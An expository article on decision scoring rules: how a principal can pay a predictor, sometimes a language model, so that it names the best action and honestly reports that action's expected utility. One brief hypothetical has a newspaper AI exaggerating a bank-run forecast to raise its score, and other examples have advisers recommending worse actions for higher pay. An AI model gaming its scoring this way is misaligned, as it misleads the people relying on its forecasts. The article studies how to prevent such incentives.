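# Scoring rules that elicit a single predictor's best action and its expected utility

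## The request to the predictor and what its pay can depend on

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying a predictor who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal chooses the action, receives whatever the outcome is worth, and pays the predictor. The predictor may be a person or a machine, and knows more than the principal about what each action would lead to. Because the principal cannot directly check whether the advice is honest, it announces beforehand how the payment will depend on the advice and on later events, and it looks for a formula under which honesty pays best.

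The subject grew out of work on scoring probability forecasts, much of it by meteorologists. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) contains the main results for a single predictor. It proves that a principal who always follows the advice can give the predictor a strict incentive to name the best action and honestly report its expected utility. Except in edge cases, such a principal cannot enforce honesty about anything else in the forecast of outcomes.

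### The order of events

Suppose a firm must choose between enlarging its factory and launching a new product, and it asks one consultant who knows the market better than it does. Either project will lose 2 million, gain 3 million or gain 8 million. The consultant believes the probabilities of these outcomes are 20, 50 and 30 percent for the factory, and 50, 0 and 50 percent for the product.

1. The firm announces the payment formula and binds itself to it.
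2. The consultant names a project and hands in a forecast for it.
3. The firm carries out that project.
4. Both sides see how the project turns out.
5. The firm pays the amount that the formula gives for this forecast and this result.

Advice from software can follow the same sequence. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) describes arrangements in which language models submit plans and forecasts, a principal acts on them, and payment comes later.

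The payment can depend only on the report and the observed result. If the firm enlarges the factory, nobody ever learns what the product would have earned, so the payment cannot depend on that. A firm that always takes the project that looks best cannot ensure an honest forecast for the product merely by asking for one and leaving the consultant unsure how it will be used. Suppose two consultants agree about the factory and disagree about the product, but would both honestly favour the factory. If either one hands in the other's report, the firm still enlarges the factory, and the expected payment is the same as the other consultant's. Honesty therefore cannot be strictly better than copying for both of them. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of this argument in a more general setting.

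The firm could learn more by sometimes choosing a project at random, but it would have to accept a real chance of carrying out a project it believes to be worse. Chen and colleagues themselves call this "certainly not ideal and possibly noncredible", since the firm will be tempted to go back on its word once it has the report. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the firm always chooses the project that looks best. Under that assumption, it makes little difference whether the firm asks for a recommendation or for forecasts of both projects, because either way the consultant's report decides which project the firm will try.

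### Paying for a forecast that nobody acts on

The tools for this problem come from a simpler one, in which a forecaster predicts an event that neither the forecaster nor the principal can affect. An outcome distribution is the set of probabilities a predictor assigns to the possible outcomes of one action, and expected utility is the principal's average utility under that distribution. If the firm's utility is its profit in millions, the factory has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.5, and the product has an expected utility of 3. Here μ is the expected utility the predictor believes an action has, and m is the expected utility it reports.

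A scoring rule is a formula S(p, ω) that sets the payment for a probability forecast p once the outcome ω is known. A forecaster whose true belief is q expects to earn the average of S(p, ω) with ω drawn from q. The rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than q. Chen and colleagues point out that even a flat fee of $5 is proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. A rule strictly elicits a piece of information if misreporting it always lowers the expected score, and a strictly proper scoring rule strictly elicits the whole distribution.

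The best-known example is the quadratic rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It pays

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σp²,

where p(ω) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent and reports some chance r. After a little algebra, the rule pays 1 − 2(1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − 2r² if it stays dry. Weighting these amounts by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected score of

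0.58 − 2(r − 0.7)².

The squared term is zero at r = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so the honest report has the highest expected score, 0.58. Exaggerating by reporting that rain is certain lowers the expected score to 0.40, and hedging at 50 percent lowers it to 0.50. For any number of outcomes, the expected score is Σq² minus the sum of the squared errors (p − q)², so only the honest report p = q maximizes it.

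### Convex functions and the rules they generate

The Brier rule belongs to a large family of scoring rules that can be described geometrically, using convex functions and their subgradients. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it.

Let r be the reported chance of rain. The curve G(r) = r² + (1 − r)² falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0.5 at r = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at r = 1. It is convex, so a chord between two points on the curve lies above the curve between them. For example, the chord from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 has height 0.66 at r = 0.7, where the curve has height 0.58. The straight line that touches the curve from below at r = 0.7 has slope 0.8, which is the subgradient there. This line has height 0.82 at r = 1, where rain is certain,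 and 0.02 at r = 0, where dry weather is certain. The Brier rule pays these amounts on a report of 70 percent, 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry.

Reporting a probability r selects the straight line that touches the curve at r, and the heights of the line's two ends are the payments for the two outcomes. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to earn the height of the selected line at q. Every such line lies on or below the curve, and the line selected by reporting q meets the curve at q, so reporting q maximizes the expected payment. That maximum is the height of the curve at q.

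Any other convex curve will do in place of this one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that the converse holds as well, in a general form that makes earlier results by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage rigorous. Every proper scoring rule for forecasts comes from a convex function G, through the formula

S(p, ω) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′(p)(ω),

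where G′(p) is a subgradient, with one component for each outcome, and the dot means multiplying component by component and adding up. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, which means that its graph has no straight stretches. (The theorem needs one technical condition: scores must be finite, except that the rule may impose an infinite penalty when an event occurs that the forecaster had called impossible.)

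Curves with straight stretches are also useful, because they can strictly elicit one feature of a belief without eliciting the rest. Let G(r) be the larger of r and 1 − r, which forms a V with its corner at 0.5. The resulting rule pays 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes in a 70 percent chance of rain expects 0.7 from any report above one half, so the rule strictly elicits which outcome is more likely but gives no incentive to report the exact probability. At the corner, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient, because a line with that slope can touch the corner without rising above the curve anywhere.

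A principal may also ask for a summary number instead of a full distribution. If both sides will observe a quantity y, and the forecaster reports m and is paid −(m − y)², the forecaster maximizes their expected pay by reporting the mean they expect for y. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, give this as the standard way to elicit a mean. They also note that no scoring rule elicits the variance directly. The forecaster has to report a second number along with the mean, and the principal can then calculate the variance from the two.

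### From forecasts to advice

McCarthy's paper of 1956 contains an explicit assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, single this out as the assumption on which most later work rests, and advice breaks it. Write P_a for the outcome distribution that the consultant believes project a would have. A consultant who recommends a and attaches the forecast p expects to earn

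Σ P_a(ω) s(p, ω),

where s is the decision scoring rule and the sum runs over the outcomes. The rain forecaster controls only p. The consultant controls p and also a, and so chooses which distribution the result will come from. That extra freedom is the source of the difficulty, and because of it a formula that pays for accuracy alone can reward a predictable project over a good one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a decision scoring rule proper if, whatever the predictor believes, some honest report maximizes its expected score. An honest report names an action that the predictor believes has the highest expected utility and gives the predictor's true forecast for that action. If two actions tie for best, naming either is honest. The condition must hold for every possible belief, so a principal who could rule out most beliefs in advance would have an easier task.

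A flat fee also passes this test, so we need to ask which parts of the report a rule can elicit strictly. The firm might want only the name of the better project, or it might also want the project's expected utility, for instance to decide how much to borrow against the returns. Or it might want the full outcome distribution, because projects with the same expected utility can carry different risks. The factory's expected utility of 3.5 million comes with a 20 percent chance of a loss. A project with a 45 percent chance of losing 2 million and a 55 percent chance of gaining 8 million has the same expected utility, but a firm with thin reserves would prepare for it very differently. A rule can elicit some of this information without the rest. For example, paying the consultant a fixed percentage of profit gives them a reason to name the better project but not to forecast accurately, because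 the pay does not depend on the forecast.

### What the model assumes

The basic model has a finite set of two or more actions and a finite set of outcomes, not all equally valuable to the principal. The predictor is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximises its average score regardless of how much the score might vary. It cares which action the principal takes only because the action can affect its pay. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that risk neutrality may not always hold, but consider it a reasonable assumption when the possible reward is fairly small.

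The predictor already has its beliefs and spends nothing on research, so the scoring rule has to elicit its information but not pay for acquiring it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, study the related problem of experts who bear costs to learn anything. The model also leaves the payment out of the principal's utility, so it does not penalise an expensive rule.

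Arguably, the assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the principal can measure its utility afterwards. A firm might use profit or the change in its value, but it is much less clear what a ministry or a hospital would use. The predictor must also be unable to manipulate the measurement. Della Penna states the general principle as a ban on advisers writing their own answer key.

### Names in the literature

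The main papers use some of the same terms for different things. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) seems to have been the first to study rules of this kind. It allows only two outcomes, good and bad. The predictor forecasts the chance of the good outcome under every action, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast. Othman and Sandholm call a rule "quasi-strictly proper" if it leads the principal to the best action and strictly elicits the forecast for that action, though forecasts for the other actions may be false. With two outcomes, the chance of the good one determines both the expected utility and the whole distribution, so a rule cannot elicit one without the other.

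Chen and colleagues use "decision scoring rule" for a formula with more inputs: the principal's probability of choosing each action, the action it takes, the forecasts for all the actions, and the outcome. They designed it for principals who choose at random. Their "recommendation rule" is closer to what Oesterheld and Conitzer study.

| Work | Term | What the predictor reports | How the principal chooses |
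|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm | quasi-strictly proper rule | a forecast for every action | takes the action with the best forecast |
| Chen and colleagues | decision scoring rule | a forecast for every action | draws an action at random, usually with some chance for each |
| Chen and colleagues | recommendation rule | a recommendation and a forecast of its result | follows the recommendation |
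| Oesterheld and Conitzer | decision scoring rule | a recommendation and a forecast of its result | follows the recommendation |

The meaning of "proper" also varies between papers. Oesterheld and Conitzer use it for honesty about both the recommendation and the forecast. Boeken and colleagues use it only for correct forecasts, and call a rule "incentive compatible" when the reports that maximise the predictor's score also maximise the principal's utility. They call a rule "quasi-strictly proper" when it strictly rewards correct forecasts for the action taken and gives no incentive to lie about the other actions.

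## Why pay for accuracy alone leads to bad recommendations

Suppose the firm pays its consultant by the Brier rule, applied to the forecast for whichever project the consultant recommends. The expected score of an honest forecast is then the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38 for the factory and 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.50 for the product. If the firm pays $100,000 per point, the consultant expects to earn $12,000 more by recommending the product, even though they believe the factory would earn the firm $500,000 more on average.

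The consultant still gives an honest forecast for the product, 50, 0 and 50 percent, because the Brier rule penalises a false forecast for the chosen project. Their only false statement is that the product is the better project, and the firm cannot check it because it never enlarges the factory. Raising the fee does not help. Doubling the payment per point doubles the expected payment for each project, and a fixed bonus adds the same sum to each, so the consultant still expects to earn more by recommending the product.

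### Worse actions that are easier to predict

Othman and Sandholm showed that the problem arises even with two outcomes, success and failure. In their example, the predictor believes that one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The predictor reports a probability of success for each action, and the principal takes the action with the higher forecast. The principal pays the predictor by the logarithmic rule, here 1 + log₁₀ p(ω).

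If the predictor is honest, the principal takes the better action and the predictor earns 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70, whatever happens. But the predictor can also report that the better action has almost no chance of success, while forecasting the worse one truthfully at 0.25. The principal then takes the worse action, and the predictor expects

0.25 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.75) ≈ 0.756.

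The predictor loses no pay for the false forecast, because the principal never tries the action it concerns. The predictor would still gain if the logarithms were taken to another base, but by a different amount.

The gap can be much larger. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with n possible outcomes, where the best action makes all of them equally likely and another action always produces the same bad outcome. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast pays 2/n − n × (1/n²) = 1/n for the best action and 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad action. With ten outcomes, the predictor earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

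This preference for predictable outcomes comes from the same convexity that makes scoring rules useful for forecasting. Because the expected score from honest reporting is strictly convex, a forecaster who learns more before reporting expects to earn more. The rain forecaster who expects a score of 0.58 would expect 1 if they could first learn for certain whether it will rain. This gives a weather forecaster a good reason to study the weather, but a consultant can get the same increase without learning anything, by recommending a project whose result they already know.

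### The honest expected score must rise

Any rule that rewards good recommendations has to overcome this preference. Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 5 shows that, with two outcomes, a rule that strictly elicits the best action must have an honest expected score G(p) that rises with p, the probability that the recommended action succeeds.

Suppose G(low) is greater than G(high) for some pair of probabilities, low and high. A predictor might believe that one action succeeds with the high probability and every other action with the low one. This predictor earns G(high) by honestly recommending the best action, but earns more, G(low), by recommending a worse action with a truthful forecast for it. The rule is therefore not proper, because under a proper rule bad advice must not earn more than good advice, whatever the predictor believes. If G(low) equals G(high), the predictor earns the same either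 way and has no reason to prefer the better action. Only a strictly increasing G always gives the predictor a reason to recommend the better action.

The proof gives a simple test for any proposed rule. We plot the honest expected score against the expected utility of the recommended action, and reject the rule if the curve ever falls. With two outcomes, the success probability p determines the expected utility μ. For example, if success is worth 8 million and failure costs 2 million, then μ = 10p − 2, so the curve has the same rises and falls whether we plot it against p or μ.

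For the Brier rule, the curve is p² + (1 − p)², as it was for the rain forecaster, and its lowest point is at p = 0.5. With the values just given, the curve falls as μ rises from −2 to 3, so the rule fails. A predictor paid this way would choose an action with a 25 percent chance of success, which scores 0.625, over one with a 70 percent chance, which scores 0.58.

For two outcomes, the test also works in the other direction if the rule is proper for forecasts. Whatever action the predictor recommends, an honest forecast maximizes the expected score. If the curve never falls, an honest forecast for the best action has an expected score at least as high as an honest forecast for any other action. So no report has a higher expected score than recommending the best action with an honest forecast.

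With three or more outcomes, the plot may be a cloud of points instead of a curve, because projects with the same expected utility can have different scores. For example, the factory has a Brier score of 0.38, while a riskier project with the same expected utility, which loses money 45 percent of the time, has a score of 0.505. A scoring rule is unsuitable for a decision if any point lies below and to the right of another. The factory's point lies below and to the right of the product's, so the Brier rule is unsuitable for the firm's decision.

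### Why symmetric rules fail

Most familiar scoring rules treat all outcomes alike. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" in both the forecast and the result would leave the payment unchanged. Gneiting and Raftery call such rules symmetric, and examples include the Brier and logarithmic rules. Othman and Sandholm prove in Theorem 6 that no symmetric rule can elicit both the best action and its expected utility.

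This follows directly from the rising-score condition. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecast of a 10 percent chance of success has the same expected score as an honest forecast of a 90 percent chance. In general G(p) = G(1 − p), so G cannot rise over the whole range from p = 0 to p = 1. A symmetric rule could avoid rewarding bad advice only if G were constant, and then the principal would essentially be paying a flat fee.

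The symmetry is reasonable when the principal only wants to know what will happen. A meteorologist deserves as much credit for correctly forecasting a dry day as a wet one. But a principal choosing an action wants success, and a symmetric rule does not depend on which outcome the principal prefers. The Brier rule would be safe if the principal knew beforehand that every action had at least an even chance of success, because the predictor's expected score rises with the probability of success over that range, but few principals who need advice will know this.

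### Correcting for difficulty

One could try to solve the problem by adjusting the score for how hard each action's outcome is to predict. Meteorologists have long needed such a correction, because a mediocre forecaster in a place with steady weather can outscore a good one in a place with changeable weather. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual remedy, the skill score. It measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made.

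Skill scores of this kind are generally improper even for ordinary forecasts. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier version, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but this result is of little help to a firm making one large decision.

Robert Winkler found a version that remains proper. His *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) starts from the observation that the usual symmetric rules give honest forecasters their lowest expected score at a probability of one half. Winkler developed asymmetric rules that better reflect a forecaster's skill, and applied one of them to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. The principal picks a baseline probability c. The predictor's payment is the improvement in score over a forecast of c, divided by the improvement that a correct forecast of certainty would have made on the same side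 of c. If the underlying score is the Brier rule, an honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects

((p − c)/(1 − c))² when p is above c, and ((c − p)/c)² when p is below it.

Under Winkler's method, the expected score is 0 at the baseline and 1 when the chance of success is 0 or 100 percent, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes. The expected score therefore still falls as the chance of success rises toward the baseline, and increases only after that. With a baseline of 25 percent, an action with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected score of 0.36. The predictor would recommend it over any action whose chance of success is between 10 and 70 percent.

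| Chance of success | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule, 1 + log₁₀ p(ω) | Winkler's quadratic rule, baseline 0.25 | 1 for success, 0 for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table gives an honest predictor's expected score under each rule. Only the score in the last column never falls, but that payment doesn't reward an accurate forecast, and neither does a percentage of profit.

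Winkler's rules are asymmetric, but they put the curve's lowest point in the wrong place for this purpose. A strictly convex curve falls everywhere to the left of its lowest point, so moving that point from one half to 25 percent shortens the falling stretch without removing it. The principal can remove the falling stretch only by putting the lowest point at a success probability of zero, as Othman and Sandholm's working rule does.

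### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A predictor can have similar incentives even when nobody has asked for a recommendation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that alter events simply because people read them. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

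p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces 10, 60 or 90 percent, the resulting probability will equal the one it announced. Under the Brier rule, its expected score is 0.82 for announcing 10 or 90 percent, but only 0.52 for announcing 60 percent. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the announcement that will probably save the bank to the one that will probably ruin it.

The AI can score even higher by exaggerating. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 94.6 percent, and its expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, the highest any announcement can get. The consultant could choose a predictable project and then forecast it honestly, but the AI has to use one number both to influence the outcome and to forecast it, so it gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper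 scoring rule, there are cases in which the predictor prefers an inaccurate forecast. Some of these cases arise even when only one forecast would be exactly accurate once announced and people respond only weakly to forecasts.

### One market for each action

The economist Robin Hanson proposed getting advice from betting markets. In *Policy Markets* (1996), he imagined bets on whether the United States would go to war, which the organisers would call off if Bill Clinton lost the coming election. The price of these bets would estimate the chance of war if Clinton won. A second set, called off if Clinton won, would estimate the chance of war if he lost, and voters could compare the two.

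Hanson developed the idea in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets". A company choosing between several actions would open a market for each, use the prices to choose one, and void the markets for the others. Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) that organisations willing to try this were hard to find, but that some trials have begun in the last few years.

Nobody can learn what the untaken actions would have led to, so voiding their markets seems fair, but it also lets a trader lie about those actions without penalty. Chen and colleagues show how this happens in a market that uses the Brier rule. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

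A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of profit in the final forecasts. The current market forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

If this trader is honest, they lower the solar forecast to 1/3 and leave the wind forecast alone. The company then invests in wind and voids the solar market. The trader earns nothing because they did not change the wind forecast, even though their information saved the company from a mistake.

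Instead, the trader can correct the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then invests in solar and voids the wind market, so the false wind forecast doesn't affect the trader's score. By the trader's beliefs, the corrected solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9, compared with 3/9 for the forecast it replaced. The trader therefore expects to gain 2/9 by steering the company into the worse investment.

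The trader profits by correcting the market's error. If the previous forecast for an action was r and the trader believes the true probability is p, an honest correction earns 2(p − r)² on average. This payoff is zero when p equals r and rises as p moves away from r in either direction, so it fails the test in the same way as Winkler's rule, with the previous forecast as the baseline. The trader wants the company to take the action that the market has misjudged most, whether the market was too optimistic or too pessimistic about it.

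Conditional markets can also mislead when every trader is honest. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a two-coin experiment inspired by a critic who writes as Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers would reveal which type coin B was a day before the markets closed, then flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

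Traders reasonably bid the price of coin B far above coin A's, because if coin B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. Hanson calls this decision selection bias, and attributes it to information that arrives after traders set the prices but before the decision. He suggests remedies such as letting people with inside information trade and announcing the timing of the decision just before it happens. These measures would not stop the solar trader, whose lie works even though no news arrives between the last forecast and the investment.

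Another trader who shared the liar's beliefs might trade next and restore the wind forecast from 0 to 2/5. The company would then invest in wind after all, and the second trader would earn an expected 0.32 for the correction. But nobody can correct whoever trades last, and a principal with only one predictor has nobody else to correct a false forecast.

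## Building a rule that elicits the best action and its expected utility

Paying for accuracy fails because the predictor can expect to earn more by recommending a worse action. The simplest remedy is to make the predictor's pay rise and fall with the principal's utility. The predictor then recommends the best action, but the principal doesn't learn that action's expected utility. To also get an honest estimate of it, the principal has to make the size of the predictor's stake depend on the report. We assume for now that the principal gets no private information before acting.

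### A fixed share

A share pays the predictor one unit for each unit of utility the principal obtains. If the firm gives its consultant 0.01 shares, the consultant receives 1 percent of the result. The consultant expects to receive $35,000 from the factory and $30,000 from the product, so they recommend the factory. Oesterheld and Conitzer give payment in shares as their first example of a proper decision scoring rule. Any positive number of shares strictly elicits the best action.

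The consultant has to bear losses at the same rate as profits. Suppose the firm pays 1 percent of any profit but claims nothing back after a loss. The consultant then expects 0.01 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8) million, or $39,000, from the factory and 0.01 × 0.5 × 8 million, or $40,000, from the product. They recommend the product, because its 50 percent chance of losing money no longer lowers their expected payment. Many ordinary bonus schemes also reward profits without penalizing losses.

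Della Penna describes a similar payment for cases in which the advice cannot affect what the principal observes. For example, a principal deciding whether to carry an umbrella will see the weather either way, so it can pay the adviser according to what the recommended choice would have been worth, even if it ignored the recommendation. The firm cannot do this because it sees only the result of the project it carries out.

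### The general formula

Let y be the utility that the principal obtains, and m, as before, the reported expected utility. (If the predictor hands in a full forecast, the principal can calculate m from it.) The principal chooses a convex function F, and a subgradient f of F that is never negative. It pays

S(m, y) = F(m) + f(m)(y − m).

As with the rain forecaster, the payment is the height, at y, of the line that touches the graph of F at m, but the horizontal axis now shows utility instead of the chance of rain.

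The proof that the rule is proper has three steps. Suppose the predictor recommends an action that it believes has expected utility μ, while the best action has expected utility μ*.

1. For a given report, the payment is a straight-line function of y, so the predictor's expected pay depends only on the average of y. That expected pay is F(m) + f(m)(μ − m).
2. Because f(m) is not negative and μ is at most μ*, switching to the best action cannot lower this amount. It is therefore at most F(m) + f(m)(μ* − m).
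3. This last expression is the height, at μ*, of a line that never rises above F. It is therefore at most F(μ*), which is exactly what the predictor expects if it recommends the best action and reports m = μ*.

The argument covers every combination of a bad recommendation and a false estimate. For example, the predictor cannot gain by recommending a bad action and overstating its value.

The rule strictly elicits the best action if F is strictly increasing, because a predictor can expect at most F(μ) from an action worth μ. Equivalently, f(m) must be positive at every m above the lowest possible utility. The rule strictly elicits the expected utility if F is strictly convex, meaning that f always increases, because a line that touches the graph of F at a false report then lies strictly below the graph at the true value. Strict convexity also ensures strict elicitation of the best action,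 since f starts at zero or above and must be positive after that if it always increases. The reverse does not hold. For example, a fixed share has a constant f, so its F is a straight line and not strictly convex.

This is Theorem 5.1 of Oesterheld and Conitzer, restricted to the case where the principal has no private information. They also prove that every proper rule has this form, apart from edge cases. Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove a more general result in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. For any payment that is a straight-line function of what the agent privately knows, truth-telling is optimal exactly when the payment comes from a convex function and its subgradients.

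### What changes when the forecaster also gives advice

Statisticians already had a closely related formula for eliciting a mean. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971. Under mild conditions, a penalty induces forecasters to report the mean only if it has the form

φ(y) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(y − m),

where φ is convex. The squared error (y − m)² is the case φ(m) = m². The absolute error does not have this form, and it elicits the median. For the factory, the median is 3 million and the mean is 3.5 million. Gneiting shows how misleading the wrong penalty can be with a simulated asset price that fluctuates wildly. A statistician who reported the true expected price every day had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who always answered 0.05 did slightly better, with 0.96.

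Reversing the sign turns Savage's penalty into a payment of φ(m) + φ′(m)(y − m) − φ(y). This is the decision scoring rule with an extra term, −φ(y), which depends only on the result. It has no effect on what a weather forecaster reports, but a consultant can change its value by recommending a different project. If the firm pays −(y − m)², an honest consultant's expected payment is minus the variance of the project's profit, so the rule again favours predictable projects over good ones.

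To turn a rule for eliciting a mean into a rule for advice, the principal must therefore remove the term that depends only on y and ensure that the slope φ′ is never negative.

### Selling shares at rising prices

The formula looks less arbitrary after a rearrangement:

S(m, y) = f(m) · y − (m · f(m) − F(m)).

The first term is what f(m) shares pay. The second term does not depend on the result, so we can think of it as the price of those shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret every proper rule as a sale of this kind, in which the principal offers shares in its project and charges more for each additional share.

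Take f(m) = m and F(m) = m²/2, with utilities between 0 and 1. The price starts at zero, and once the predictor holds q shares, buying slightly more costs q per share.

Suppose the predictor believes that the recommended action is worth 0.6. Each share is then worth 0.6 to it, so it buys until the price reaches 0.6. It now holds 0.6 shares, worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The price rose steadily from 0 to 0.6, averaging 0.3, so the predictor paid 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Its net gain is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18, which is F(0.6).

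If the predictor stops at 0.5, it passes up shares that cost less than they are worth, and its gain falls to 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.125 = 0.175. If it continues to 0.7, it pays more for the last few shares than they are worth, and its gain is also 0.42 − 0.245 = 0.175. The principal can infer the predictor's estimate from the price at which it stops buying. The predictor doesn't have to trade step by step, because reporting m amounts to naming the price at which it wants to stop.

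A graph of f shows the predictor's gain and payment as areas. The shares bought by reporting the true value m are worth m · f(m), the area of a rectangle with sides m and f(m). When the price list starts at zero, the area under the curve is F(m), the predictor's net gain, and the rest of the rectangle is the price it pays. If f(m) = m, the curve is the rectangle's diagonal, so at m = 0.6 the gain and the payment are both 0.18.

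In Theorem 5.4, Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the rule from the price list. When the predictor already holds q shares, the price of the next share is the report m at which f(m) = q. The total price of a holding is the area under this price list (Theorem 5.5), plus a constant that the principal can choose. The principal can also give the predictor some shares at the start.

The price list must be the same for every action, since a consultant who could buy shares in the product more cheaply might recommend the product for that reason. The total price must also depend only on the number of shares. If two reports led to the same number of shares at different prices, the predictor would always make the report with the lower price, even when the other was true.

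The same formula appears in a 1981 result of Roger Myerson on selling, which Frongillo and Kash derive from their theorem. It concerns a buyer who privately knows what each unit of a good is worth to them. A seller can get the buyer to reveal this value only if the quantity sold never falls as the stated value rises, and the quantities then determine the payments up to a constant. The predictor's estimate μ corresponds to the buyer's value per unit. But the number of shares must also not be negative, because the predictor, unlike an ordinary buyer, can make its shares more valuable by recommending a better action.

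### A short menu of prices

Any rule that elicits a mean can be broken down into decisions about whether to buy. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that each of Savage's penalties is a weighted mixture of elementary penalties, one for each price θ. They illustrate an elementary penalty with an investor who can pay θ now for an uncertain revenue y. The investor should buy if the expected revenue exceeds θ, and the penalty is how much less they make than someone who knew y in advance would. In the sale of shares, the weight at θ is the number of shares on offer at about that price, and reporting m amounts to buying every share priced below m.

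The principal may prefer to offer only a few prices. Suppose it gives the predictor 0.1 shares and offers three more lots of 0.3 shares each, at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 per share. A predictor that believes the action is worth 0.6 buys the first two lots. It would do the same at an estimate of 0.55 or 0.7, so the principal learns only that the estimate lies between 0.50 and 0.75. In this case f is a step function and F is piecewise linear.

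The menu still strictly elicits the best action because every predictor gets 0.1 free shares and so owns part of the project. Without the free shares, a predictor whose best action was worth 0.2 would buy nothing and would have no reason to prefer that action to one worth 0.1.

A menu with a single price may be enough for a yes-or-no question. If the firm will borrow only when the project's expected profit exceeds 3 million, it can offer one lot at that price and see whether the consultant buys. A principal might instead keep the continuous price list but accept only round numbers as reports. Frongillo and Kash note that people whose beliefs are more precise than the permitted reports will choose a nearby permitted report. Ehm and colleagues prove that, under any of these rules, if two reports err in the same direction, the one further from the truth never has the higher expected score.

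The predictor must actually receive the gains and losses that the price list implies. Ehm and colleagues consider an investor who pays tax at 50 percent on profits and cannot deduct losses. Such an investor declines some purchases that would be worthwhile on average. For example, suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of producing a utility of 1, and otherwise produces 0. Without tax, a predictor facing the price list f(m) = m buys 0.6 shares. With this tax, it expects

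0.3(q − q²/2) − 0.4(q²/2) = 0.3q − 0.35q²

from buying q shares, and stops at 3/7, or about 0.43. The principal would then read an honest calculation as a serious underestimate.

### The quadratic rule

Doubling the number of shares and the total price gives a rule that is easy to remember:

S(m, y) = 2my − m².

Here F(m) = m² and f(m) = 2m. A predictor who recommends an action with expected utility μ and reports m expects a score of 2mμ − m², which equals μ² − (m − μ)². The μ² term rewards a valuable action, provided that utilities are not negative, and the −(m − μ)² term penalises an inaccurate estimate.

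Suppose the best action is worth 0.6 and the only alternative is worth 0.5. The table shows the predictor's expected pay.

| Reported value | Recommends the action worth 0.6 | Recommends the action worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A predictor who recommends the better action and reports its expected utility truthfully earns 0.36. A predictor who recommends the worse action can earn at most 0.25, by reporting that action's expected utility truthfully. A predictor who recommends the better action but claims it is worth 0.9 earns 0.27, because they have bought shares at prices far above their value.

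This is also the rule that Othman and Sandholm found for two outcomes. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an action's expected utility is its chance of success, p. The formula pays 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure.

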